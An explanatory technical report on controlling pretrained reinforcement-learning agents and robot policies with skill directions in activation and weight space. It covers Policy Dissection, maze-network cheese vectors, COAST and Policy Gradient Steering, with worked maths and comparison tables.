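# Controlling pretrained reinforcement-learning agents with skill directions in latent and weight space

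## What a skill direction is and how it changes an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. A trained agent usually does one job in one manner, and making it move more slowly, pass the ball more often or take another route would ordinarily mean training it again. Using a skill direction takes less work than retraining. A skill direction is a fixed list of numbers that someone scales up or down and adds to the agent's internal numbers to make a particular behaviour more or less likely. Even a very small internal change can affect what an agent does. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed one number inside an agent trained to find cheese in mazes, and it often headed for a spot they had picked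 instead.

### From observation to action

An agent repeatedly receives an observation (such as a camera image or the position of the pieces on a chessboard), takes an action, and gets back a reward, which is a single number. Training searches for behaviour with the largest expected return. *ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard form of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

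The policy is the part of the agent that selects the action. It is a function, in this report always a neural network, that maps an observation o to a probability for each possible action a, written π(a | o).

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a second list b, and puts the result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone:

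h₁ = ReLU(W₁o + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on.

The list h is the layer's activation for that observation, with one entry per unit. The last layer gives every action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

The matrices W and the lists b together are the weights, usually written θ. The activations change with every observation, but the weights stay the same once training is over. The maze network has 3.5 million weights, and the layer that Mini and colleagues edited produces 32,768 activations. A frozen policy is one that is controlled without changing its weights.

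### Three places to intervene

The most direct intervention changes the activations at a chosen layer, replacing h with h + αv, where v is the skill direction and α is the steering strength. Setting α to zero gives the original policy, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. One simple choice of v is a contrast vector, which is the average activation over cases with some feature (such as cheese in the maze) minus the average over cases without it.

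Some activation edits replace values instead of adding to them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) sets a chosen group of units to a constant. The size of the change therefore varies between observations, because it depends on what the units would otherwise have produced.

A direction can also act on the weights. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the task vector, which is a direction in weight space. The experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the network, which means training it a little further on one task, and subtracts the old weights θ from the new ones. The difference is the task vector τ, and the controlled policy has the weights θ + ατ. Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned network, while α = 0.5 halves the change in weights and α = 2 doubles it, both without further training.

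Adding a vector to the activations shifts them by the same amount for every observation, while the effect of changing a weight matrix depends on the observation. If T is the part of τ that belongs to one layer's matrix, the layer now computes (W + αT)h + b, which equals the old result plus αTh, and h varies with the observation. However, a task vector that changed only b would have the same effect as adding a constant vector before the ReLU.

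The third place is an input built into the policy for this purpose, so controlling the agent doesn't require altering the network's internals. Peng and colleagues train a policy π(a | s, z) for simulated human figures, where s is the state of the body and its surroundings and z is a skill code, a list of numbers that specifies which behaviour to produce. During pretraining, z varies at random. The training objective favours movements that resemble a collection of human motion clips. It also favours movements from which z can be identified, so different codes come to produce recognisably different motions. Afterwards, a second, higher-level policy learns to choose z for a particular goal, such as running to a target and knocking it over.

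"Latent space" can mean either the space of a layer's possible activations or the space of possible skill codes. A direction in one space has no meaning in the other.

The term "low-dimensional", often used for this kind of control, refers to the number of coefficients left to choose: one α for one direction, or α₁, α₂ and α₃ for three, instead of thousands of activations or millions of weights. It does not describe the direction itself, which would have 32,768 entries for the maze network's edited layer. Having so few coefficients limits the behaviours available. Three directions can produce only the behaviours that some mixture of them produces, and it takes experiments to find out whether the wanted behaviour is among them. Steering vectors can also need much less storage than weight changes. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, steered a chess network towards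 three kinds of tactical move with vectors that take 1,152 numbers to store, against 663,552 for comparable changes to the weights.

### A choice between two actions

If a policy has only two actions, "up" and "down", and both logits are 0 for some observation, each action has a probability of 0.50. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activation from which the network computes it, plus a constant. Adding αv to that activation therefore changes each logit by α times the same weighted sum of v. If this sum is 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", the probability of "up" becomes e^α / (e^α + 1).

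The same push changes the action probabilities much less when the policy already strongly favours one action. The right-hand column below shows an observation for which the logit of "down" starts 4 higher.

| Steering strength α | Probability of "up", actions level at the start | Probability of "up", "down" ahead by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

So a direction changes close decisions and barely affects lopsided ones, at least at moderate strength. Even when the options start out equally likely, the second unit of α adds less probability than the first (0.15 against 0.23), and doubling the strength almost never doubles the effect on behaviour.

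### Why directions need not add up

Applying two directions to a network's activations can change the logits by something other than the sum of their separate effects, because the ReLU is nonlinear. For example, a unit whose value before the ReLU is −1 outputs 0. If two directions each raise that value by 0.8, either one alone brings it to −0.2, and the output stays at 0. Together they bring it to 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.6 and the input to later layers changes.

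A second push can also change the output less than the first. A unit at +1 drops to 0.2 after a push of −0.8, but another push of −0.8 lowers the output only to 0, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0.

Two task vectors can interact even without the ReLU. If one adds T₁ to the first of two successive matrices and the other adds T₂ to the second, the product becomes (W₂ + T₂)(W₁ + T₁), which includes a term T₂T₁ that neither task vector produces alone. This term is small when the changes are small, but its size in a real network and the number of units close to the ReLU's threshold have to be measured for that network.

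### Robots that take instructions

Much of the early evidence came from game-playing agents and simulated bodies, and a good deal more now comes from robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor actions. Engineers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) say in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning in simulation is an increasingly common further stage. Many VLAs have learned only by imitation, but they are still policies, and the interventions described above work on them in the same way.

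The usual test bed is *LIBERO*, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It has 130 simulated tabletop tasks, each with a written instruction (such as to open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it), 50 human demonstrations, and a goal condition that the simulator checks automatically. VLA studies commonly use only 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten (*RoMAN-Flow*, 2026). One suite varies the layout, one the objects and one the goal, and the fourth consists of longer tasks.

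Six recent models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) succeed on these tasks 96.5% to 98.1% of the time, which leaves a steering method almost no room to show an improvement. A high score also doesn't show that a policy is robust. The 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) lost 25 to 42 percentage points when testers changed conditions such as the objects, the camera or the robot's starting position before the episode began.

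### How to judge an intervention

Tests of a skill direction should measure success at the original task as well as the target behaviour, because a policy can show more of the behaviour while getting worse at its task. The target behaviour might be measured by passes completed, the height of the arm, or the share of mazes in which the agent reaches the chosen square. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a constant push increased height as intended but did not produce a high rate of task success.

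Retention is the share of a skill's earlier performance that remains after either an intervention aimed at a different skill or several interventions acting together. The two values can differ, so it is worth checking which one an author means. Poupart and colleagues use a variant of the second. They divide a skill's improvement when several vectors are active by its improvement when only its own vector is active, and report the lowest ratio. A value of 1 means that no skill lost any of its gain.

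Action KL measures how much an intervention changes the policy's choices. The value of α cannot be used for this, since one vector may be a hundred times longer than another. For a single observation, action KL is the sum, over all actions, of π(a | o) × ln[π(a | o) / π′(a | o)], where π is the policy before the intervention and π′ the policy after it. Researchers average this over many observations. In the two-action example with equal logits, α = 1 gives an action KL of 0.12 and α = 2 gives 0.43. When the logit for "down" starts 4 higher, α = 1 gives only about 0.01. Poupart and colleagues set competing methods to the same action KL, 0.1 in their main chess comparison, and then compare how much of the intended behaviour each produces. Action KL does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, and an average can hide a large change in a few decisive situations.

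A random-direction control tests whether any sufficiently large disturbance would have had the same effect. The experimenter adds a random vector of equal size and looks for the same result. When Poupart and colleagues tried to make a simulated football team pass more, the unmodified policy completed an average of 6.0 passes a match. It completed 29.8 with their vector but only 5.6 with a random vector of the same length and nearly the same action KL, so the choice of direction clearly mattered here. It is less clear whether their vector made the team play worse. The average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, but it varied so much between matches that the change may be noise.

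For VLAs, steering can also be compared with adding the desired behaviour to the instruction. Häon and colleagues did this on a real robot arm and found that the added words had a weaker effect than steering. This may be a weak baseline, because Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that the VLAs they tested tended to ignore their instructions completely.

### Four views and four questions

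Researchers disagree most about where a direction should come from. Some think ordinary training already puts usable directions into the policy, so they look for them there. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), for example, runs a trained agent for a few episodes, matches its units to its movements, and then activates those units to call up a skill. Others, such as Poupart and colleagues, would state the wanted behaviour as a reward and compute the direction from that, though both approaches may end up adding a vector to the same layer. Advocates of task arithmetic prefer to find the change by fine-tuning and to combine skills as differences between weights. Still others would build adjustable skills in from the start, with a skill code present throughout pretraining, a view that fits the work of Peng and colleagues.

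These views differ on four questions. Can someone apply one direction, or several at once, without damaging the policy's other skills? Does a direction found in one setting still work with a different maze, opponent or kitchen? Does it work in a separately trained agent, given that training runs from different random starting points can produce the same behaviour with different internals? And if adding a vector slows a robot arm, does it act through the mechanism the policy normally uses to control speed, or does it slow the arm in some other way?

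## The view that a trained policy already contains usable directions

A policy earns reward by acting differently in different situations. A driving policy has to slow down behind another car and speed up on a clear road, so its activations must differ between the two cases, and its later layers must respond to the difference. Adding that difference to the activations on a clear road should make the car slow down.

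Looking for such differences in a trained policy can take as few as five episodes and doesn't require writing a reward for the new behaviour. This is useful for behaviours like a backflip, which are hard to describe as a reward.

The argument can fail in two ways. A network may carry information that its later layers hardly use, in which case changing that information will have little effect. The difference between the network's activations in two situations may also vary across environments, in which case a vector measured in one maze or kitchen will not work in another. Experiments are needed to find out how often either happens.

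### Policy Dissection

Neuroscientists have found that electrically stimulating particular areas of a primate's motor cortex produces recognisable movements, and they have mapped which area corresponds to which movement. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* applied this idea to neural networks in 2022 with a four-step method.

First, the researchers run the trained policy for five episodes and log the output of every unit at every time step. They also log the body's speed, height, turning rate and similar measurements.

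The second step matches units to movements by frequency. The method cuts each recording into overlapping windows of 64 time steps and uses a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the signal fluctuates at each frequency in each window. It then compares every unit with every movement and adds up the differences over all windows and frequencies. For each movement, the unit with the smallest average difference becomes its "motor primitive". Because the method compares frequencies, a unit can still match a movement that follows it after a short delay. However, many things about a walking robot repeat once per stride, so a unit with a different function could match just as well.

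In the third step, the researchers describe each behaviour as a change in a few movements and list the units that go with them. A backflip by Cassie, a two-legged robot, requires more height, more pitch (forward or backward rotation) and more force at the knees, so it needs three units. If the knees push unequally and the robot starts to roll sideways, a fourth unit can correct the roll.

The last step puts a person in charge. Pressing a key overwrites the listed units with fixed values until the person presses another key or a time limit runs out. To choose the sign of each value, the method measures the average phase difference p between the unit and the movement, which is how far apart they are in their cycles, and computes

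ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π.

This is 1 if the two rise and fall together, 0 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and −1 if one rises while the other falls. The unit's output becomes cρ. The researchers usually chose the size c by trying several values and watching the robot, but a feedback controller can also set it from the gap between the current and desired speed or heading.

Overwriting one unit moves the activations along a direction with a single non-zero entry. The match in the second step is only a correlation, so the evidence that a unit controls a movement comes from what happens when someone presses the key.

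The main test used a driving simulator. The policy had learned on 50 maps with about two cars each and no obstacles. The 20 test maps had about six cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people with driving licences helped the policy either by triggering units or by temporarily taking over the steering and throttle.

| Who controls the car | Episodes that reach the destination | Collisions per episode | Time steps with human input |
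|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 75% | 3.37 | none |
| Policy, with a person triggering units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Policy, with a person taking over the controls | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

The rise from 75% to 95% can't be credited to the directions alone, because the person could see the cones and decide when to go round them. The last column is more informative, because it shows that a couple of key presses per episode worked as well as driving the whole way by hand. The policy must therefore have carried out a sensible manoeuvre once someone had triggered it. The column counts only key presses, though, and the units can stay overwritten for longer. The comparison didn't test keys that trigger randomly chosen units, so we can't tell how much the frequency matching contributed.

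The result held with another training algorithm and other network designs. A policy trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm also went from 75% to 95%. With a person's help, policies with six hidden layers instead of two reached 90%, and policies with ReLU units reached 88%.

In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross ground scattered with trees. It had learned to walk on bumpy terrain and could sense only its own body, so it could not detect the trees. Without human control, it covered an average distance of 6.55 before getting stuck. With a person triggering the units for turning and speed, it covered 16.94, close to the 18.64 covered by a policy that had a camera and had trained among the trees.

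The most surprising demonstration uses Cassie. Its policy was rewarded only for moving forward, yet the researchers could make Cassie crouch, jump, walk on tiptoe and do a backflip, and a person combined some of these skills to get it through an obstacle course. The researchers report no success rate, but the demonstration suggests that a policy's units can produce movements that its training task did not require.

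The researchers also tested precision by taking a policy trained to follow a turning command on another four-legged robot, fixing that command at zero, and steering the robot through a single unit instead. The robot held its heading about as accurately as it did with the command. However, training with a turning command encourages a policy to develop a turning unit, so the result is weaker evidence about policies trained without such a command.

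All of these policies took a short list of measurements as input and produced continuous motor actions. The researchers listed image-based networks and discrete actions as untested. Both have since been tested, and Häon and colleagues have overwritten groups of units in VLAs, though they chose the units by their relation to words rather than by frequency.

### The maze network

Mini and colleagues studied a policy that sees a picture of a whole maze and moves one square at a time. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right.

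When the cheese could be anywhere, the policy sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. The informative mazes have a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 such mazes. It reached the cheese less often when the cheese was far from the decision square or from the corner, and the researchers could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time using three such distances.

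The layers of this network scan the picture with small filters. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, whose positions correspond roughly to positions in the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. The researchers moved the cheese around and found eleven channels with positive values wherever the cheese was.

To test whether the policy used these channels, they replaced the activations in all eleven with values recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else. So the channels mostly carry the position of the cheese, but they must also carry something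 else.

A broader measurement gave a weaker contrast. Across every open square in 30 mazes, swapping the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when its place was random. Swapping eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. The effect may look so small because the average includes many squares where the agent has no real choice.

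The researchers often redirected the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55, one of these channels, to +5.5 at the position where they wanted the agent to go.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at each step of the shortest route, which makes long and short routes comparable. On 13×13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 for each.

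These scores are not success rates. An agent that picks the correct action with a probability of 0.65 at each step has about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step route without a mistake, though it may still arrive after a detour. Squares were harder to target if they were far from the route to the top-right corner or in larger mazes. The edit raised the score above that of the unmodified policy at every distance, but often not enough to get the agent to the target square.

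Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese that the researchers didn't find. Searching by eye can find some channels that work, but it can't show how many others do the same job.

### Why subtracting the cheese vector worked

The cheese vector is a contrast vector made from just two observations. With the agent on its starting square, Mini and colleagues recorded the activations h of that same layer with the cheese in the maze and again with the cheese removed, and took the difference:

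v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese).

They then added αv at every step of the episode. With α = −1, the policy became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 test mazes. Setting α = +1 had almost no effect. Other values of α made no appreciable difference in either direction.

The first result follows mostly from the definition of v. On the starting square, subtracting v from h(with cheese) gives exactly h(without cheese), so the later layers receive the same input as in a maze with no cheese. The match is no longer exact once the agent moves, because its position also affects the activations. In many mazes the agent still behaved just as it did when the researchers removed the cheese. In a few it did not, so "hiding the cheese" is a good but incomplete description of what subtracting v does.

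Adding v on the starting square gives h(without cheese) + 2v, or twice the usual cheese signal. If the later layers only detect whether cheese is present, doubling the signal should have no further effect. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it fits two other results. Setting an activation to +5.5 creates a signal where there was none, and that edit did attract the agent. Also, a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position. A vector for a general interest in cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

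The agent still found its way through the maze when the cheese vector was subtracted, but a control vector of random numbers of similar size made its movements somewhat incoherent.

Reversing the sign of α therefore does not reliably reverse a vector's effect on behaviour. Adding a second vector, for attraction to the top-right corner, worked, but subtracting it had little effect. Researchers who find a contrast vector need to test both signs, and whether the vector changes the policy's goals or only its representation of the maze. Whether the cheese channels should be called goals is also disputed.

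### One set of channels for several goals

The maze network had one object to look for, so it could dedicate channels to it. In a later experiment, researchers trained a smaller network on a harder task, Heist, a maze game in which the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. They expected each object to have its own channels, like the cheese channels Mini and colleagues had found.

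They put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor. The same channels responded to every object, and their average activation rose and fell in almost the same way as the agent approached. The correlation between objects was 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another. The overall level of activation differed from object to object.

That suggested a crude intervention, adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In the notation of the previous section, this is a direction v whose entries are all 1. The researchers tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm. The unmodified agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. With α = 4.8 in a late layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time. With α = −5.8, it went to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way, although it more often collected nothing at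 extreme values of α. Steering towards or away from one object with a contrast vector, as in the cheese experiment, worked far less well.

Nobody could have determined these values from the activations beforehand. In an earlier layer, an offset of +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, but in the later layer, sending it there required a negative offset. The gem was hardest to reach through the later layer (3% at best) and easiest through the first layer (50%).

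Part of the explanation is that the activations are strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent has yet to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects each object. The average of one channel went from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. The researchers call this pattern spatial gating. Adding a positive number to all the activations makes them resemble those from later in the episode, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This doesn't explain why adding a negative number leads the agent to the red key, and the researchers say they are unsure.

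A test of the gating idea set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. It avoided the zeroed arms whichever objects were in them, and 13 of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the effect. This is stronger evidence than the offsets because the network produces zeros in normal play. Most of the edits that redirected the agent by changing a single position needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they show that the agent can be redirected but not how it usually chooses.

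The researchers trained several sparse autoencoders, and single features still responded to more than one object. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They are a standard tool for separating mixed signals, so this result bears on the possible objection that each object already had its own signal, mixed with the others.

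The Heist results come from one game and one small network, mostly from a single saved copy of it, but they make it less likely that a policy will have one channel for each goal. Some directions in this network redirect the agent very well, but the researchers found the best ones by trying a range of values and observing where the agent went.

### Changing the state instead of the activations

Some work with latent spaces involves no editing, though its results can sound the same as those of work that does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024) studied policies that land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. They noticed that a policy tended to behave differently in different regions of the latent space formed by the last hidden layer's activations, and they called these patterns behavioural modes.

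For each failed landing, they looked for a successful one that began with similar activations, and picked a point b from later in the successful episode as a target. They then searched for a sequence of actions that would bring the spacecraft to a state whose activations lay as close as possible to b. If φ(x) stands for the activations in state x and T is the end of the planned sequence, the search minimises

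‖b − φ(x_T)‖,

subject to the physics of the spacecraft and the limits of its engines. The planned actions replaced the policy's own for a while, and neither the weights nor the activations were altered by hand.

In one failed episode, the craft dropped straight to the ground without firing its main engine and earned a total reward of −115. The planned actions raised the reward to +241, above the 200 that counts as solving the task. In a second episode, where the craft had hovered without landing, the reward rose from −58 to +228. The method also worked in reverse, lowering one reward from +245 to −116 and another from +233 to −79.

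These four cases show that a position in latent space can be a useful target for planning, but not that adding a vector would have steered the policy. The planned actions slowed the fall and brought the craft closer to upright, and most controllers would do better from there, so the improvement may have come from the physical state rather than the latent target. To separate these explanations, Remman and colleagues would have had to plan towards an equally good physical state without using the activations. The method also needs equations for the craft's motion, and they simplified the simulator by removing its random disturbances.

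### Successful and failed attempts by robots

Researchers can add cheese to an image of a maze or remove it, but they can't easily do the same with a robot's competence in a kitchen, so for robots they have compared successful episodes with failed ones. The simplest version of this is contrastive activation addition, a method from work on language models. It subtracts the activations in failed episodes from those in successful ones and adds the resulting vector to the policy's activations while the robot works.

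A single vector may be too simple for this. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same two groups of episodes to build a filter instead. Most of the VLAs they steered combine a vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction, with an "action expert", which turns the result into motor commands. COAST intervenes in the action expert because the researchers suspected that the vision-language model often represents what the task requires but the action expert does not fully use this information.

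They first let the robot attempt a task 15 times and record the activations at one layer. From the successful attempts they compute a covariance matrix R, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and which of them vary together. The filter for the successes, called a conceptor, is

C = R(R + g⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and g is a setting that controls how much gets through. Along a direction in which the activations have variance λ, the filter multiplies them by λ/(λ + g⁻²). With g = 1, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 9%.

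They build a second conceptor from the failures and combine the two so as to keep what varies in the successes and not in the failures:

C_steer = (C_success⁻¹ + (I − C_failure)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹.

If the success filter multiplies a direction by s and the failure filter multiplies it by f, the combined filter multiplies it by 1/(1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1). When s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the result is 0.82. When both are 0.9, it is only 0.10, because variation that occurs in successes and failures alike does little to predict the outcome.

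During a new attempt, the policy uses (1 − β)h + βC_steer h in place of h, where the strength β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.3, the first direction in the example keeps 95% of its size and the second keeps 73%.

COAST shrinks all directions, some much more than others, instead of adding a skill direction, and the size of the change depends on the current activations. A contrast vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, whereas each conceptor subtracts its group's average and captures only the spread. If a direction always had a slightly higher value in successes and hardly varied otherwise, it would appear in the contrast vector, but COAST would suppress it.

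Miao and colleagues compared the methods on object layouts that the robot had not seen before. The table gives success rates for three VLAs (π0.5, π0-FAST and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5) and for Diffusion Policy, which is not a VLA. LIBERO-10 is LIBERO's suite of longer tasks, MetaWorld consists of short tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa has kitchens whose layout, objects and lighting change each time.

| Policy and tasks | No steering | Contrast vector | Sparse autoencoder | COAST |
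|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (ten tasks) | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (ten tasks) | 71% | 71% | 79% | 82% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% |

The COAST column shows results with a single filter per task. Many of these models produce an action by refining random numbers over several steps, and using a separate filter for each step brought π0.5 to 80% on LIBERO-10.

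The contrast vector helped by at most 10 percentage points and sometimes not at all. Miao and colleagues' explanation is that a single vector captures only part of the difference between success and failure. The activations they edited in π0.5 have 1,024 entries, and that difference occupies about 1% of the space, or roughly ten directions. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the number of directions, because COAST also multiplies the activations instead of adding to them and uses their spread instead of their averages.

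Failed attempts are not always needed. A filter built only from successful attempts reached 56% with π0.5 on RoboCasa, about the same as the full method. On LIBERO-10 it reached 63%, well below the full method's 76%.

The largest gains came from VLAs saved early in fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues used these copies because fully trained VLAs rarely fail on LIBERO or MetaWorld, which would have left too few failures to learn from. The rise from 43% to 76% therefore shows that a half-trained policy contains more ability than its unsteered success rate reflects, but not that steering can improve finished policies that already succeed more than 96% of the time. The RoboCasa results are better evidence that steering can improve fully trained policies, because GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy were fully trained and gained 16 and 13 points.

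Fine-tuning on the same 15 attempts did worse than COAST throughout, and it lowered π0.5's success rate on all three sets of tasks. Fifteen attempts are very few for fine-tuning, though, so this is stronger evidence about what to do when data is scarce than about which method is better in general.

COAST also worked on a real robot arm. Miao and colleagues had π0.5 open a drawer, close a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet, with 15 trials of each task. Steering raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points. They built the microwave filter from only one successful attempt, and the steered robot still closed the microwave in 46% of trials.

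These are the best results so far for directions found by observation in robots. They depend on the label "success", which applies to a whole episode rather than to any particular action. If a robot fails mostly when the bowl starts out of easy reach, the difference between its successes and failures will partly reflect the bowl's starting position.

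## The view that directions should be fitted to a behavioural goal

Comparing successful and failed episodes shows how an agent's activations differ between them, but not which change to the activations would make success more likely. For example, a driving agent that has turned left sees different streets from one that has turned right, so their activations differ. Adding that difference at the junction might only make the policy act as if it had already turned left.

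Other researchers therefore write a reward for the wanted behaviour and calculate which change to the activations would raise it. Differentiating through the policy's later layers shows how much each activation affects each action. A contrast vector lacks this information, so it can have large entries for activations that the later layers hardly use, whereas the derivative for such an activation is close to zero.

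### Policy Gradient Steering

Poupart and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Policy Gradient Steering (PGS) in July 2026. They run the frozen policy for a few episodes and score them with a temporary reward for the new behaviour. For each decision they compute G_t, the return from time t onwards, and the gradient

∇ₕ log π(a_t | o_t).

This is a list with one entry per activation. Each entry gives the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action would rise if that activation rose slightly. The steering vector is the average of these gradients, weighted by how well things went afterwards:

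v = average of (G_t − b) ∇ₕ log π(a_t | o_t),

where b is a baseline, such as the average return in the batch.

To see why v points towards a higher return, let J(v) be the expected return of a policy that adds v to its activation at every step. The probability of a whole episode, P, is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient of the expected return is the expected value of the return times ∇log P. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear because they don't depend on v. With undiscounted returns, this leaves

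∇J = E[Σ_t G_t ∇ₕ log π(a_t | o_t)] at v = 0.

G_t can replace the return of the whole episode because an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. Subtracting the baseline b makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value, because action probabilities always sum to 1 and so the gradients of their logarithms average to zero over the policy's own choices.

For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to go up or down. Let w be the weights that produce the "up" logit minus those that produce the "down" logit. The gradient is 0.5w for "up" and −0.5w for "down". If going up earns +1 and going down earns −1, multiplying each gradient by its return gives 0.5w both times. The two episodes push the activations in the same direction, even though the agent started both with the same activation.

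The episodes can also come from another policy μ. Each term then gets an extra weight π(a_t | o_t)/μ(a_t | o_t), which corrects for the two policies choosing actions with different probabilities. The correction is only approximate because μ also visits different situations.

### Choosing the strength

The gradient describes only small changes reliably, so Poupart and colleagues can set α from a limit ε on the action KL. They use the Fisher information matrix,

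F = average of ∇ₕ log π(a | o) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)ᵀ,

taken over recorded observations and the policy's own actions. The number vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of actions change as the activation moves along v. If it is large, even a small α changes the policy a lot.

Action KL is zero when α is zero and can never be negative, so it starts out flat and then curves upwards. For small α,

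action KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv, which gives α = √(2ε / vᵀFv).

With ε = 0.1 and vᵀFv = 0.8, α is √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5. Doubling the length of v would quadruple vᵀFv and halve α, so the length of v doesn't affect the final push.

The approximation gets worse as the push grows. In the earlier example with two level actions, vᵀFv is 0.25. The formula predicts an action KL of 0.125 for α = 1 and 0.50 for α = 2, while the true values are 0.12 and 0.43. In Poupart and colleagues' gridworld test, the measured action KL was 0.097 with a limit of 0.1.

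The formula sets only the size of the push. Replacing v with F⁻¹v would also change its direction, favouring changes that gain the most reward for a given change in the policy. Poupart and colleagues leave this for future work.

### The two-route gridworld

The test environment is a small grid with an upper and a lower route from the start to the goal. The policy learned only to reach the goal, and took the upper route 43% of the time. Poupart and colleagues used episodes from the frozen policy to try to make it prefer one route.

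Besides the contrast vector and COAST, they tried K-Steer, which trains a classifier to recognise the wanted behaviour from the activations and moves the activations towards that class. They chose each method's strength using separate validation episodes. The last column gives the results when each method had only one successful episode per route to learn from.

| Method | Upper route, when steering up | Lower route, when steering down | Upper route, from two episodes |
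|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Contrast vector | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| PGS | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The contrast vector did no better than the random one. PGS came close to fine-tuning with one gradient calculation and 32 stored numbers, whereas fine-tuning changed 484 weights. At the same action KL, PGS reached 0.80 and fine-tuning reached 0.83.

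PGS edited two hidden layers and the other activation methods edited only one, but PGS still reached 0.81 when it edited only that layer, so the extra layer doesn't explain the gap. It is also unclear whether more data would help, since PGS reached 0.86 with 16 episodes, 0.72 with 32 and 0.85 with 64. The gridworld is tiny, though the method has also worked in chess and football.

Using one vector everywhere can make the agent's choices worse in some states. In one set of fits, PGS raised the probability of going up at the start from 0.42 to 0.73. But it also made upward moves more likely on the square above the goal, where the agent should go down, and the probability of the correct move there fell from 0.93 to 0.75. The average path became slightly longer in the main test, rising from 4.36 steps to 4.54.

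### Why the contrast was zero at the fork

The agent chooses its route on the starting square. This policy is feed-forward, so its activations depend only on the current observation. An agent about to go up and an agent about to go down therefore have the same activation h there, and the contrast between them is h − h = 0.

A contrast vector averaged over the whole episode is nonzero, because the agent sees different squares after it has chosen a route. This vector describes the difference between being on the upper route and being on the lower one, so there is no particular reason to expect it to make the agent go up at the start, and in this experiment it didn't. PGS avoids the problem because the gradients for "up" and "down" differ even when the activation is the same.

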